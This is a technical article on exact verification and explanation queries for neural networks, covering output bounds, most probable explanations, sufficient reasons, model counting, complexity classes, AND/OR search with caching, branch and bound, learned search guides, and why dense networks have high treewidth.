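# Exact explanation and verification queries over tractable parts and classes of neural networks

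## The questions and what counts as an exact answer

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets so that the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. After training, the weights are fixed, and the network is an ordinary mathematical function. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

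A network's output for a single input is quick to compute, but many questions about a network concern a whole range of inputs. An aircraft engineer wants to know whether any combination of sensor readings could lead a collision-avoidance network to give a dangerous instruction. A rejected applicant wants to know which facts in the application were enough, by themselves, to determine the decision. An exact query is a question of this kind that a program answers with a guarantee, without sampling or heuristic error. Testing a million inputs and finding no fault does not provide that guarantee, because an untested input could still produce one.

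Exact queries fall into four types: output bounds and verification, most probable explanations, sufficient reasons, and counts or probabilities. They come from different research fields and take different inputs, but a reader can answer all of them by hand if the network is small enough.

### A network with two inputs

Take the function

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

on the unit square, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. It is a network with two hidden neurons whose outputs add up. Call the prediction positive when f ≥ 0.5 and negative otherwise. Some queries need inputs that take only the values 0 and 1, which leaves the four corners of the square. Others need probabilities, so suppose that on the corners the inputs are independent, with P(x1 = 1) = 0.3 and P(x2 = 1) = 0.6.

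| Corner (x1, x2) | ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | ReLU(x1 − x2) | f | Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | negative | 0.28 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | negative | 0.42 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | positive | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | positive | 0.18 |

At the corners of the square, f equals x1, so x2 has no effect. Elsewhere in the square, x2 can change the output. For example, f is 0.5 at (0.5, 0) and 0 at (0.5, 0.5).

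### Output bounds and verification

An output bound query takes a network and a region of inputs and returns the largest or smallest value of the output on that region. On the unit square, the largest value of f is 1, which f reaches everywhere on the edge x1 = 1. We can confirm this by checking each combination of active and inactive neurons. Output bounds are useful when the output controls something, such as a steering angle, and must stay within limits.

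A verification query adds a set of outputs. It is the yes-or-no question whether any input in the region gives an output in that set. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, put the same problem the other way round, as deciding whether every input that meets a precondition P gives an output that meets a postcondition Q:

for all x, P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

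A counterexample is an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. The program must either find one or prove that none exists. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 networks that each map five measurements of two aircraft's relative position and speed to one of five advisories. One of its properties requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

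Another common property is local robustness, which means that every input within a distance ε of a given input gets the same prediction. The prediction at (1, 1) is robust for ε = 0.25, because f never drops below 0.5 when each coordinate moves by up to 0.25 inside the square. It is not robust for ε = 0.3, because f(0.7, 0.7) = 0.4. An exact bound for a region is enough to answer all such threshold questions about it. Conversely, repeating the yes-or-no query with adjusted thresholds gives increasingly close estimates of the bound.

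### Most probable explanations

Given a probability distribution over a set of variables and the observed values of some of them, the most probable explanation (MPE) is the most probable joint assignment to all the unobserved variables. The standard setting is a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable has a table of probabilities conditional on its parents. *Best-First AND/OR Search for Most Probable Explanations* (2012) mentions medical diagnosis, where the query finds a patient's most probable afflictions from clinical findings, and decoding, where it finds the most likely message behind a noisy signal.

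In the example, suppose the only observation is that the prediction was positive. Two corners remain, and the MPE is (1, 1), with probability 0.18 against 0.12 for the other corner. *On the Robustness of Most Probable Explanations* (2012) treats the assignment and its probability as separate answers because changing a parameter can change the probability without changing the assignment. If P(x1 = 1) rises to 0.4, the MPE is still (1, 1), but its probability is now 0.24. If P(x2 = 1) is 0.5 instead, the two positive corners tie.

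Marginal MAP is the query for the most probable assignment to some of the variables, after summing over the others. *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (Park and Darwiche, 2011) gives the example of a faulty machine, where the engineer wants the most likely combination of working and broken components and has no interest in the signals between them. Park and Darwiche warn that computing the MPE and reading off the components usually gives the wrong answer. The small network shows how this can happen. Suppose the only observation is that x1 is at least as large as x2. That leaves (0, 0) at 0.28, (1, 0) at 0.12 and (1, 1) at 0.18. The MPE is (0, 0), where x1 is 0. But x1 = 1 has a total of 0.30 over its two corners, so the marginal MAP answer for x1 is 1. The most probable prediction is also positive, although the network classifies (0, 0) as negative.

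### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient-reason query takes a network and one input and returns a set of the input's features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Some papers call such a set an abductive explanation. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary journal that leaves its decisions to a machine. A rejected author learns that the paper had more than 10 pages and type smaller than 11 points, and that, given those two facts, nothing else in it could have changed the outcome.

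For the prediction at (1, 1), {x1 = 1} is a sufficient reason, because f is then 1 for every value of x2. {x2 = 1} is not, because (0, 1) is negative. The full input is always a sufficient reason for its own prediction, so people look for small ones. "Small" can mean minimal, so that no feature can be dropped, or smallest, with the fewest features possible. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) uses a classifier that separates common hollyhocks from other roses by four yes-or-no features. For a flower with all four, deciduous foliage and heart-shaped leaves are a sufficient reason. So are deciduous foliage, large flowers and a light green stem. This second set is minimal, because dropping any of its three features breaks the guarantee, but it is not the smallest. Finding a minimal set and finding a smallest one can require very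 different amounts of computation.

Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, also asks which minimal changes to the input would lead to a different decision. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) calls a set of features contrastive if changing their values can alter the prediction. At (1, 1), the smallest contrastive set is {x1}. The applicant can learn what settled the case from a sufficient reason and what to change from a contrastive set.

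### Counts and probabilities

Verification determines whether any input violates a property. A trained network can often be expected to have a few such inputs, so it is more useful to know how many there are. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) count the inputs to a network that satisfy a given property. They use this to count the slightly altered images that a classifier gets wrong. Another use is to assess fairness by counting the cases in which changing only a sensitive attribute, such as gender, leaves the prediction unchanged.

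Two of the four corners are positive, so the probability of a positive prediction is 1/2 if all corners are equally likely. Under the probabilities in the table, it is 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.3. Checking for a sufficient reason is a special case of counting. Here x1 = 1 is a sufficient reason for a positive prediction because both ways of completing the input are positive, while x2 = 1 is not because only one of the two is.

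### Exact, sound, complete, approximate

A verifier is a program that answers verification queries. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. A program that reported every property as true would meet this definition of completeness, but a complete verifier in the usual sense is also sound. Given enough time, it answers every verification query correctly.

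A sound method need not compute anything exactly. In the example, each neuron's output is at most 1 on the unit square, so f is at most 2. This bound is correct but loose. It is enough to prove that f never exceeds 2.5, but not that f never exceeds 1.5, which is also true. A loose bound is enough for many purposes. *Fast and Complete* (2020) builds on the fact that any sound lower bound of at least zero proves that an output is never negative, so the exact minimum isn't needed.

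Sampling errs in the opposite direction. The largest value among a thousand random points of the square cannot exceed the true maximum and will typically fall short of it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an entrant, SobolBox, that works this way. It samples inputs, improves on the most promising ones and reports that a property holds if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Any counterexample it returns is real, but its developer calls a verdict that the property holds "high-confidence but unsound", because a violation may lie between the samples. The competition penalizes wrong verdicts heavily. A correct verdict earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns none, and a wrong verdict loses 150 points.

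Between exact answers and plain samples lie approximations with a guarantee. For counting, Baluta and colleagues fix a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and require that with probability at least 1 − δ the reported count r satisfies

N / (1 + ε) ≤ r ≤ (1 + ε) N,

where N is the true count. With N = 1,000 and ε = 0.25, r must lie between 800 and 1,250. Ordinary Monte Carlo sampling does not deliver this. It can estimate a proportion to within a percentage point, but if one input in a trillion violates the property, a sample of a million will almost certainly contain none, and the estimate of zero is wrong by an unbounded factor. Baluta and colleagues use hashing to divide the solutions at random into small cells, count one cell completely with a logic solver and scale up. The result carries a guarantee, though it is still not an exact answer.

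### How hard the questions are

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work grows with the size of the input, here the size of the network.

- P holds the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, such as computing f at a given point. A query in P is tractable.
- NP holds the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. A verification query belongs here, with a counterexample as its certificate.
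- coNP is the mirror image, with certificates for "no". Whether a property holds throughout a region is a question of this kind, and so is whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason.
- #P holds the problems of counting certificates, such as the number of positive corners.

For ReLU networks, an input may not work as a certificate, because inputs are real numbers and might need too many digits to write down. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) uses a known fix, which is to guess whether each ReLU neuron is active and passes its input on, or inactive and outputs zero. Once these phases are fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program finds a counterexample or rules one out in polynomial time. The difficulty is the number of possible guesses, since n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases.

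No known method avoids this growth in general, because a network can encode an arbitrary logical formula. One benchmark in the competition turns random formulas into ReLU networks with one hidden layer, so that a formula has a solution if and only if some input drives one output to at least 1 while the other stays at or below 0. A fast verifier for all networks would therefore be a fast solver for all formulas, which hardly anyone believes is possible. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that checking a property is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in coNP, even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

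Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder still. A program must search among sets of features and solve a coNP problem to check each candidate, which puts the query in the class Σ₂ᵖ. Marginal MAP requires a search and, for every candidate, a sum over many cases. Park and Darwiche place it in the class NP^PP, above both MPE and computing a probability. Barceló and colleagues compared three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs. Free binary decision diagrams, which include decision trees, are graphs of variable tests in which no path tests a variable twice. Perceptrons are networks without hidden layers.

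| Query | Free decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest features to change for another prediction | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a given sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Count positive inputs | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Complete" here means among the hardest problems of the class. No column is easy throughout, so "tractable model" means little unless the query is specified. The entries also describe worst cases. In a test that Ladner and colleagues report, a leading complete verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness queries on six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. It timed out on 2,994 queries, about 5 per cent, but the share was over 14 per cent for one of the networks.

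### Three ways to make a query feasible

One way to make exact queries tractable is to restrict the class of models. Audemard and colleagues examined nine explanation and verification queries and found all nine tractable for decision trees and none for binarized networks, whose weights and activations each take one of two values. Neural additive models, which apply a separate small network to each feature and add up the results, lie in between. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that finding a smallest sufficient reason for these models takes only a linear number of verification queries. It also proves that letting even a small fixed number of features interact within each term makes the problem as hard as it is for general networks. Even a restriction that seems strong may not make verification tractable, since according to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) it stays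 NP-complete for ReLU networks only four neurons wide.

Another is to examine only part of the network. A benchmark for language systems in the 2026 competition verifies only a classifier with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, leaving out the large model that turns sentences into vectors. The guarantee then covers only the classifier. Leaving out part of a network can change the answers. In the example, deleting the neuron ReLU(x1 − x2) leaves a network that is positive at one corner instead of two. The probability of a positive prediction falls from 0.3 to 0.18, and the only sufficient reason at (1, 1) is then the whole input.

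The remaining option is to shrink the input region. Within 0.25 of (1, 1), x1 + x2 − 1 is always positive, so one neuron's phase is fixed and only two of the four phase combinations remain. Most verification benchmarks use small regions around known inputs for this reason. One set of queries about indoor robot vision allows camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. Safety certificates for controllers instead need a property that holds over the whole range of states, and the competition's networks for that task have only two to six inputs.

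### Exact about the question posed

Each of these choices is part of the question, and different choices can give different answers that are all exact. Half of the corners are positive, but the positive region covers only 5/16 of the unit square. The set {x1 = 1} is the smallest sufficient reason at (1, 1) if x2 may take any value. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses a definition in which the free features move only within ε of their original values. Under that definition, with ε = 0.25, the empty set is sufficient because every input within that range is positive.

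The formal question can also differ from what the person meant to ask. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a specification should cover the inputs a network will receive in use, but that usually nobody has a precise mathematical description of those inputs. Small regions around training examples are used instead.

Rounding can also make a proof fail to apply to the deployed network. Proofs usually concern a network that computes with real numbers, but deployed networks round, and the result depends on the order of operations. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0 or 1 depending on which operation is done first. Szász and colleagues built networks that use such differences to behave differently in deployment than in the verified model, and none of the verifiers they tested detected this. The competition's organisers met a milder form of the problem and changed their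 rules for 2026. They now run each claimed counterexample through one fixed piece of software. If the output meets the specification only to within 0.0001, the tool that submitted it keeps its points, but the result no longer counts as proof that a rival tool was wrong.

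## How search exploits independence in graphical models

A brute-force search for a most probable explanation compares every joint assignment to the unobserved variables, and 100 yes-or-no variables have about 10³⁰ joint assignments. Exact programs can still answer such queries for some models with more than a thousand variables, because each variable in those models depends directly on only a few others.

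### Factors and separation

A graphical model is a probability distribution written as a product of small functions, called factors. Each factor takes a few of the variables and returns a non-negative number for every combination of their values. In a Bayesian network the factors are the conditional probability tables. Mateescu, Dechter and Marinescu (2014), in *AND/OR Multi-Valued Decision Diagrams (AOMDDs) for Graphical Models*, use an example with six variables: the season (A), the setting of a sprinkler (B), rain (C), manual watering (D), the wetness of the pavement (F) and whether it is slippery (G). The distribution is

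P(A) P(B|A) P(C|A) P(D|A,B) P(F|B,C) P(G|F).

If every variable had two values, these tables would hold 30 numbers, while a table of all joint assignments would hold 64. For a hundred such variables with at most two parents each, the tables would hold at most 800 numbers, while the joint table would hold 2^100.

A model's primal graph shows its independence by drawing a line between any two variables that share a factor. If every path between two groups of variables passes through a third group, the first two are independent once the variables in the third have fixed values. For example, every path from the season to the slipperiness of the pavement goes through its wetness, so once we know that the pavement is wet, knowing the season doesn't help predict whether it is slippery. This separation also helps computation. Once the third group is fixed, no remaining factor contains variables from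 both of the other groups, so the product of factors splits into two products that a program can maximise or sum separately.

### Eliminating variables one at a time

Variable elimination removes the variables in some order. To remove a variable, the program multiplies together the factors that mention it, then sums or maximises over its values. The result is a new factor over the variable's neighbours in the graph.

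The two-input network from the previous section is a small example. Its corners have the distribution P(x1) P(x2), and observing a positive prediction adds a factor g(x1, x2), which is 1 at positive corners and 0 elsewhere. Summing out x2 leaves a factor of x1 alone, which is 0 at x1 = 0 and 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 at x1 = 1. Summing out x1 then gives 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, the probability of a positive prediction. If the program takes the larger term instead of the sum, the new factor is 0.6 at x1 = 1, and the final answer is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, the probability of the MPE. To recover the MPE itself, the program goes through the variables in reverse and picks the value that achieved each maximum.

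The same procedure works for both queries because multiplication distributes over addition and, for non-negative numbers, over taking a maximum: ab + ac = a(b + c), and max(ab, ac) = a · max(b, c).

The time needed to remove a variable depends on the size of the new factor. If the variable and its d neighbours at that point each have K values, removing it takes about K^(d+1) steps and leaves a table with K^d entries. The order of removal therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a central binary variable is linked to 30 other binary variables that have no links among themselves. Removing the centre first creates a table with over a billion entries, whereas removing the outer variables first creates only tables with two entries.

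Each order has a largest d, and the treewidth of the graph, w, is the smallest of these values over all orders. A tree has treewidth 1, the pavement example has treewidth 2, and a square grid with k variables on each side has treewidth k. A single factor that covers all n variables raises the treewidth to n − 1. With the best order, elimination takes time proportional to n · K^(w+1), which is linear in the number of variables and exponential in the treewidth. For binary variables, a treewidth of 20 means about two million steps per variable, and a treewidth of 60 means about 2 × 10¹⁸.

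Peyrard, Cros and colleagues (2015), in *Exact or approximate inference in graphical models*, conclude that the number of variables does not limit exact inference, and advise statisticians to check the treewidth before turning to an approximate method. This check is usually approximate, because computing the exact treewidth of a large graph is also hard. Programs use rules of thumb such as min-fill, which at each step removes the variable whose removal adds the fewest new lines to the graph. Any order they find gives an upper limit on the treewidth, and eliminating the variables in that order achieves this limit.

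### AND/OR search

Elimination must store its tables, and on hard models it often runs out of memory before it runs out of time. Plain depth-first search needs far less memory because it stores only the current path. It assigns one variable after another, multiplies the factors along the way and backtracks. But its tree has a leaf for every joint assignment, however independent the variables are.

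AND/OR search keeps memory use low and also exploits the independence. It starts by arranging the variables in a pseudo tree, a rooted tree in which any two variables that share a factor lie on the same path down from the root. To build one from a given order, the program makes the first variable the root and deletes it from the primal graph, which may split the rest of the graph into separate pieces. It then builds a tree for each piece in the same way and attaches it below the root. For the pavement model, one pseudo tree has A at the root and B below it. The tree forks at B, with D in one branch and C, F and G in the other, because manual watering (D) has no link to the remaining variables once the season (A) and the sprinkler setting (B) have values.

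The search tree has two kinds of node:

- An OR node stands for a variable. Its branches are the variable's possible values, and an explanation uses exactly one of them.
- An AND node stands for one of those values. Its branches lead to the variable's children in the pseudo tree. They are independent subproblems, and an explanation needs an answer to all of them.

For MPE, the value of an AND node is the product of its children's values, or 1 if it has no children. Each branch of an OR node assigns a value to a variable, and the child's value is multiplied by the factors that had only that variable left unassigned. The value of the OR node is the maximum of these products over its branches, and the value of the root is the probability of the MPE. Replacing the maximum with a sum gives a total probability.

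Suppose seven binary variables form a tree in which the root A has children B and C, B has children D and E, and C has children F and G. P(A = 1) is 0.4, and every other variable equals its parent with probability 0.8. Once B has a value, the best choices for D and E contribute 0.8 each, so each value of B is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The best value for B is the one that equals A, which has probability 0.8, so the OR node for B is worth 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.512. The OR node for C is worth the same, which makes each value of A worth 0.512² ≈ 0.262 before multiplying by its own probability. The most probable assignment sets all seven variables to 0 and has probability 0.6 × 0.262 ≈ 0.157.

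Plain search has 2⁷ = 128 leaves. The AND/OR tree has 32, because it never combines the choices below B with the choices below C. Each of A's two values leads to both B and C, which have two values each, so the second level has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 AND nodes. Each of these leads to two of A's grandchildren, which also have two values each, giving 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 leaves.

The search still repeats some work. The best value of D depends on B and not on A, yet the search solves for D under B = 0 twice, once for each value of A. The context of a variable is the set of its ancestors in the pseudo tree that share a factor with the variable or with one of its descendants. No other earlier variable can affect the subproblem rooted at that variable. If the program stores each answer under the values of the context, it solves each distinct subproblem once. In this example, the context of each grandchild is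 its parent, so the program solves for each grandchild once per value of the parent. Each of these two cases has two leaves, so the four grandchildren have 16 leaves in all.

| Value assignments examined | Plain search | AND/OR tree | AND/OR with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| For A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| For B and C | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| For D, E, F and G | 240 | 32 | 16 |
| Leaves | 128 | 32 | 16 |

A cache for B would be useless because B's context is A, and the search reaches B only once for each value of A. Such tables are called dead caches, and a program can identify them from the pseudo tree before the search begins and leave them out. In graphs that are not trees, a context can contain several variables. In the pavement model, the context of F is {B, C} because the season has no influence on wetness once the sprinkler and the rain are known.

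Mateescu and colleagues give general sizes for the search space. Without caching, the AND/OR tree has on the order of n · K^m nodes, where m is the depth of the pseudo tree, and a depth-first search through it needs only linear memory. The pseudo tree can be chosen so that m is at most about w log n. Caching reduces the number of nodes to the order of n · K^w but increases the memory to about the same size. For example, a chain of 1,023 binary variables has a pseudo tree 10 levels deep if the middle variable is the root and each half is split in the same way. Searching this tree without caching examines about 700,000 single-variable assignments and uses almost no memory. Searching along the chain with caching examines about 4,000. A program that is short of memory can also cache results for only some variables.

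The cache tables hold the same numbers as the factors that variable elimination creates along the same pseudo tree, so in the worst case cached search saves nothing over elimination. But it can skip parts of the table, such as those below an assignment whose probability is already zero.

### Component caching in model counting

Programs that count the solutions of logical formulas use a similar method, developed from backtracking search. In *Solving #SAT and Bayesian Inference with Backtracking Search*, Bacchus, Dalmao and Pitassi (2014) explain why the standard search does so badly at counting. For example, the formula (w or x) and (y or z) has 9 solutions among its 16 assignments. The search solves (y or z) once after setting w to true, and again after setting w to false and x to true. With n clauses of three variables each and no variables in common, the number of repeats grows exponentially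 with n, although the treewidth is only 2 and elimination takes almost no time.

A model counter with component caching simplifies the formula after each assignment and splits the rest into components that share no variables. It looks up each component in a cache, solves those that are missing, and multiplies the counts. AND/OR search also multiplies the results of independent parts and reuses answers, but it splits the problem according to a pseudo tree fixed in advance and uses the values of the context variables as its cache key. Component caching finds the splits during the search and uses the remaining set of clauses as the key.

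This difference can matter because setting a to true in the clause (a or b or c) satisfies the clause and removes the link it creates between b and c. The primal graph keeps that link whatever value a has. Two different contexts can also leave the same clauses, which a cache based on contexts would store twice. And the search may choose any unassigned variable next, with different orders in different branches, while AND/OR search has to follow its pseudo tree.

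Bacchus and colleagues prove that, with a good variable order, component caching takes time exponential in the width of the problem and otherwise polynomial, as elimination and cached AND/OR search do. They also construct a family of problems on which it is exponentially faster than the original versions of three established algorithms. These constructed problems don't show how often the extra freedom helps in practice. The freedom also makes each lookup more work, because it has to compare whole sets of clauses, while AND/OR search compares a few values.

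### Branch and bound

A counting program has to account for every assignment that contributes to the total, but a program looking for the MPE can ignore most assignments, as long as it can prove that none of them is the best. Branch and bound does this by comparing the probability of the best complete assignment found so far, called the incumbent, with an upper bound on the probability of any complete assignment below the current node. If the upper bound is no higher than the incumbent, the program discards everything below that node.

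In the seven-variable tree, suppose the search has finished the half with A = 0, and the best assignment found so far has probability 0.157. In the other half, P(A = 1) contributes 0.4, and each of the six remaining factors is at most 0.8. No assignment in that half can have a probability above 0.4 × 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.105, so the program discards the half without searching it. If the program used only the fact that probabilities are at most 1, its bound would be 0.4, and it would have to search that half.

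Mini-bucket elimination is a common way to compute upper bounds. It works like variable elimination, except that when a step would create too large a factor, the program divides the factors into smaller groups and maximises over the variable in each group separately. Suppose one factor is 0.9 at x = 0 and 0.2 at x = 1, and another is 0.1 at x = 0 and 0.7 at x = 1. Their product has a maximum of 0.14. Maximising them separately gives 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, because each group can use a different value of x. The result can be too high but never too low. A parameter called the i-bound limits the size of the groups. A higher i-bound usually gives tighter bounds, but the time and memory needed grow exponentially with it.

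The search also needs a rule for choosing which node to examine next. Depth-first search follows one branch to the end, so it finds an incumbent early and can run with little memory. Best-first search always extends the partial explanation with the highest upper bound, so it never examines a node whose upper bound is below the true optimum. Depth-first search may examine such nodes while its incumbent is still poor. However, best-first search must hold the whole explored graph in memory and produces no complete explanation until it finishes.

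### Depth-first against best-first order

Theory does not settle which order is faster in practice. Radu Marinescu and Rina Dechter compared them in *Best-First AND/OR Search for Most Probable Explanations*. Both programs searched the same cached AND/OR graph with the same pseudo tree and the same mini-bucket bounds, on a computer with 2 GB of memory. The test models included random networks, error-correcting codes, grids, family trees from genetics and ten networks from a 2006 evaluation at the conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). Some of the results were:

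| Model | i-bound | Depth-first | Best-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 34 × 34 | 12 | not finished in 1 hour | 495 s |
| Grid, 34 × 34 | 18 | 534 s, 2,647,012 nodes | 59 s, 112,955 nodes |
| Grid, 26 × 26 | 14 | not finished in 1 hour | out of memory |
| UAI network BN_134 | 18 | not finished in 30 minutes | 87 s |
| UAI network BN_129 | 16 | 640 s | out of memory |
| UAI network BN_129 | 22 | 156 s | 232 s |

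Best-first search was faster than depth-first search on most of the models, and its lead was largest where the bounds were weak. On one genetic model it was 18 times faster and examined 240 times fewer nodes. With strong bounds, depth-first search finds a near-optimal solution quickly and does little unnecessary work afterwards, so the advantage shrinks or disappears. On the random networks, best-first search was faster only at the lowest i-bounds. Best-first search failed when it ran out of memory, as it did on another genetic model with each of the two weakest bounds tried. Depth-first search finished those two runs in about two hours and an hour and a half. Superlink, a program written specially for genetic models, solved the same model in 15 seconds, faster than either search.

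A higher i-bound did not always make the search faster. On the 38 × 38 grid, depth-first search took 81 seconds with an i-bound of 14 and 658 seconds with 16. The bounds also influence which values the search tries first, so changing them can delay finding a good incumbent.

The results also show that search can take far less work than the treewidth suggests. The order used for the 34 × 34 grid had a width of 43, and a table over 43 binary variables has almost nine trillion entries, but best-first search examined about 113,000 nodes. Independence explains only part of this difference, because the bounds also removed most of the graph. In addition, 90 per cent of the grid's probability tables were deterministic, so many assignments had a probability of zero. Search can come much closer to the worst case on models without such zeros or with poor bounds.

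### Learned guides for the search

Two recent methods train neural networks to guide the search. In both, the query is still about an ordinary graphical model, not the neural network.

In *Learning to Condition*, Malhotra, Rahman and colleagues (2025) train a network to give two scores to every possible assignment of one value to one variable. The first estimates how likely the assignment is to belong to an optimal explanation. The second estimates how much easier the query becomes once the variable has that value. To produce the training data, a solver answers sample queries, then answers them again with individual variables fixed, and the program records the running time and the number of nodes.

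The tests used 14 binary models of high treewidth from UAI competitions, with 90 to 1,444 variables. The method first used its learned scores to fix up to a quarter of the unobserved variables, and SCIP, a general optimisation solver, then had 10, 30 or 60 seconds to find values for the rest. Each model was tested with 12 combinations of time limit and number of fixed variables. On 12 of the 14 models, SCIP found better explanations on average with these variables fixed than without in all 12 combinations, and on the other two it did so in 10 and 11. When a simple rule chose the variables instead, starting with those that had the most neighbours, SCIP did better than it did alone in only 40 of the 168 combinations across all models.

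These comparisons use the best explanation found within a time limit. Fixing variables beforehand gives up exactness, because a single wrong value excludes the true MPE, and anything the solver then proves applies only to the reduced problem. An AND/OR solver could often solve the original queries to optimality. With this solver, fixing the learned assignments substantially reduced the number of nodes and usually gave explanations close to the optimum. Malhotra and colleagues also use the scores inside SCIP to choose which variable to branch on and which node to examine next. Here the solver keeps the alternative branches, so wrong scores slow the search but the final answer is still exact. Used this way, the scores matched or beat SCIP's own rules on most of the models.

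The second method replaces the upper bound itself. *Learning to Bound* (Vyas, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network for each graphical model to predict, from a partial assignment, an upper bound on the log-probability of its best completion. The training labels are mini-bucket bounds, computed with an i-bound of 10 for most models. Each label takes between half a second and five minutes to compute, which is too slow to repeat at every node of a search. The trained network makes a prediction in milliseconds.

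A raw prediction can be too low to be an upper bound. On one Bayesian network, only 47 per cent of the raw predictions were valid. Vyas and colleagues therefore add a safety margin, which they choose from the errors on held-out examples so that a prediction should be valid with a stated probability, such as 95 or 99.9 per cent. They also restrict the neural network's weights so that its bound can never rise as the search assigns more variables. Without this restriction, the bounds were often tighter but rose in 28 per cent of the steps tested.

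On 30 UAI models, the bounds were often much tighter than classical ones. For the same Bayesian network, the average gap to the true value was 2.4 per cent at the 95 per cent setting, compared with 45 per cent for a classical method based on linear programming. The bounds did not always hold with the stated probability, and on one 80 × 80 grid only 17 per cent were valid at the 95 per cent setting. The paper attributes this to the 5 per cent of violations that the setting allows and to small samples, but a shortfall of 78 points is hard to explain that way. A more likely contributor is the method's correction to keep the bounds from rising, which lowers some of the margins. At the 99.9 per cent setting, all the bounds tested on that grid were valid.

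The gains in search were smaller. On models of high treewidth, after ten minutes, search with the learned bounds had found explanations whose log-probability scores were on average 1 to 6 per cent better than those found with mini-bucket bounds. On four of the seven random models, the learned bounds at the 95 per cent setting gave far worse scores than the baseline after one minute and slightly better ones after ten. There was no gain on several easier models because the baseline had already found the optimum. The baseline used an i-bound of only 4, and the solver ran with its AND/OR decomposition switched off, so the experiment doesn't show how much a learned bound would add to a well-tuned AND/OR search. Producing the training labels also took 3 to 60 hours per model, which is worthwhile only for a model that has to answer many queries.

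Branch and bound is no longer exact when a learned bound decides which nodes to discard, although Vyas and colleagues describe their approach as preserving exactness. Their guarantee applies to one node at a time, and a single bound that is too low can remove the optimum. The random models have 1,094 variables, so the path to the best explanation can have about a thousand nodes. If each bound may fail with probability 0.001, the failure probabilities along such a path add up to about 1, which leaves no guarantee for the path as a whole. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover whole paths, and note that the search remains exact if it never discards a node because of the learned bound. A solver could therefore use the learned bound to choose which nodes to explore first, and discard nodes using only mini-bucket bounds, which are never too low.

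## Why learned networks offer little independence to exploit

Elimination and AND/OR search save work when most pairs of variables in a model have no direct link, but ordinary neural networks have far too many links for this. We can measure how densely a network is linked by writing it as a graphical model and computing its treewidth.

### Neurons as factors

We can give every input and every neuron its own variable. A neuron that takes input from n units then becomes a factor over n + 1 variables, one for each of those units and one for its own output. The factor is 1 if the output is what the neuron would compute from its input values, and 0 otherwise. The product of all the factors is 1 for exactly the combinations of values that can occur in the network. If we add probabilities for the inputs as further factors, elimination can answer queries about the network as it does for any other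 graphical model. Its tables need variables with finitely many values, so we assume for now that every input and every neuron is 0 or 1.

In the primal graph, a neuron with n inputs connects every pair of variables among its n inputs and its output, so the treewidth is at least n. In the two-input network from the first section, each hidden neuron takes both inputs, and the output depends on both hidden neurons. The inputs and hidden neurons are therefore all connected to one another, which gives a treewidth of 3 for a model with five variables. Fixing x1 does not split the remaining variables into independent parts.

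A layer is dense if each of its neurons takes input from every unit in the previous layer. In a stack of dense layers with n units per layer, an edge connects every pair of the 2n variables in two neighbouring layers, so the treewidth is at least 2n − 1.

Part of the high treewidth comes from using one large factor per neuron. A program can instead add up a neuron's inputs one at a time and give each partial sum its own variable. Each factor then covers only three variables: the old partial sum, the next input and the new partial sum. For a single neuron, the partial sums form a chain, and the treewidth falls to 2. But a dense layer has many such chains, each connected to every input. Merging linked nodes never raises the treewidth, and merging each chain into a single node gives a graph that contains a complete bipartite graph, with an edge from each of the n inputs to each of the n neurons.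 A complete bipartite graph of this size has treewidth n, so splitting the sums cannot bring the treewidth below n. For layers of 100 units, elimination would need a table with about 10³⁰ entries.

Convolutional networks, which are common for images, have fewer links because each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer. But the patches overlap, which connects each pixel to its neighbours. For a 32 × 32 image, the graph contains a 32 × 32 grid, so its treewidth is at least 32 even without any dense layers at the end.

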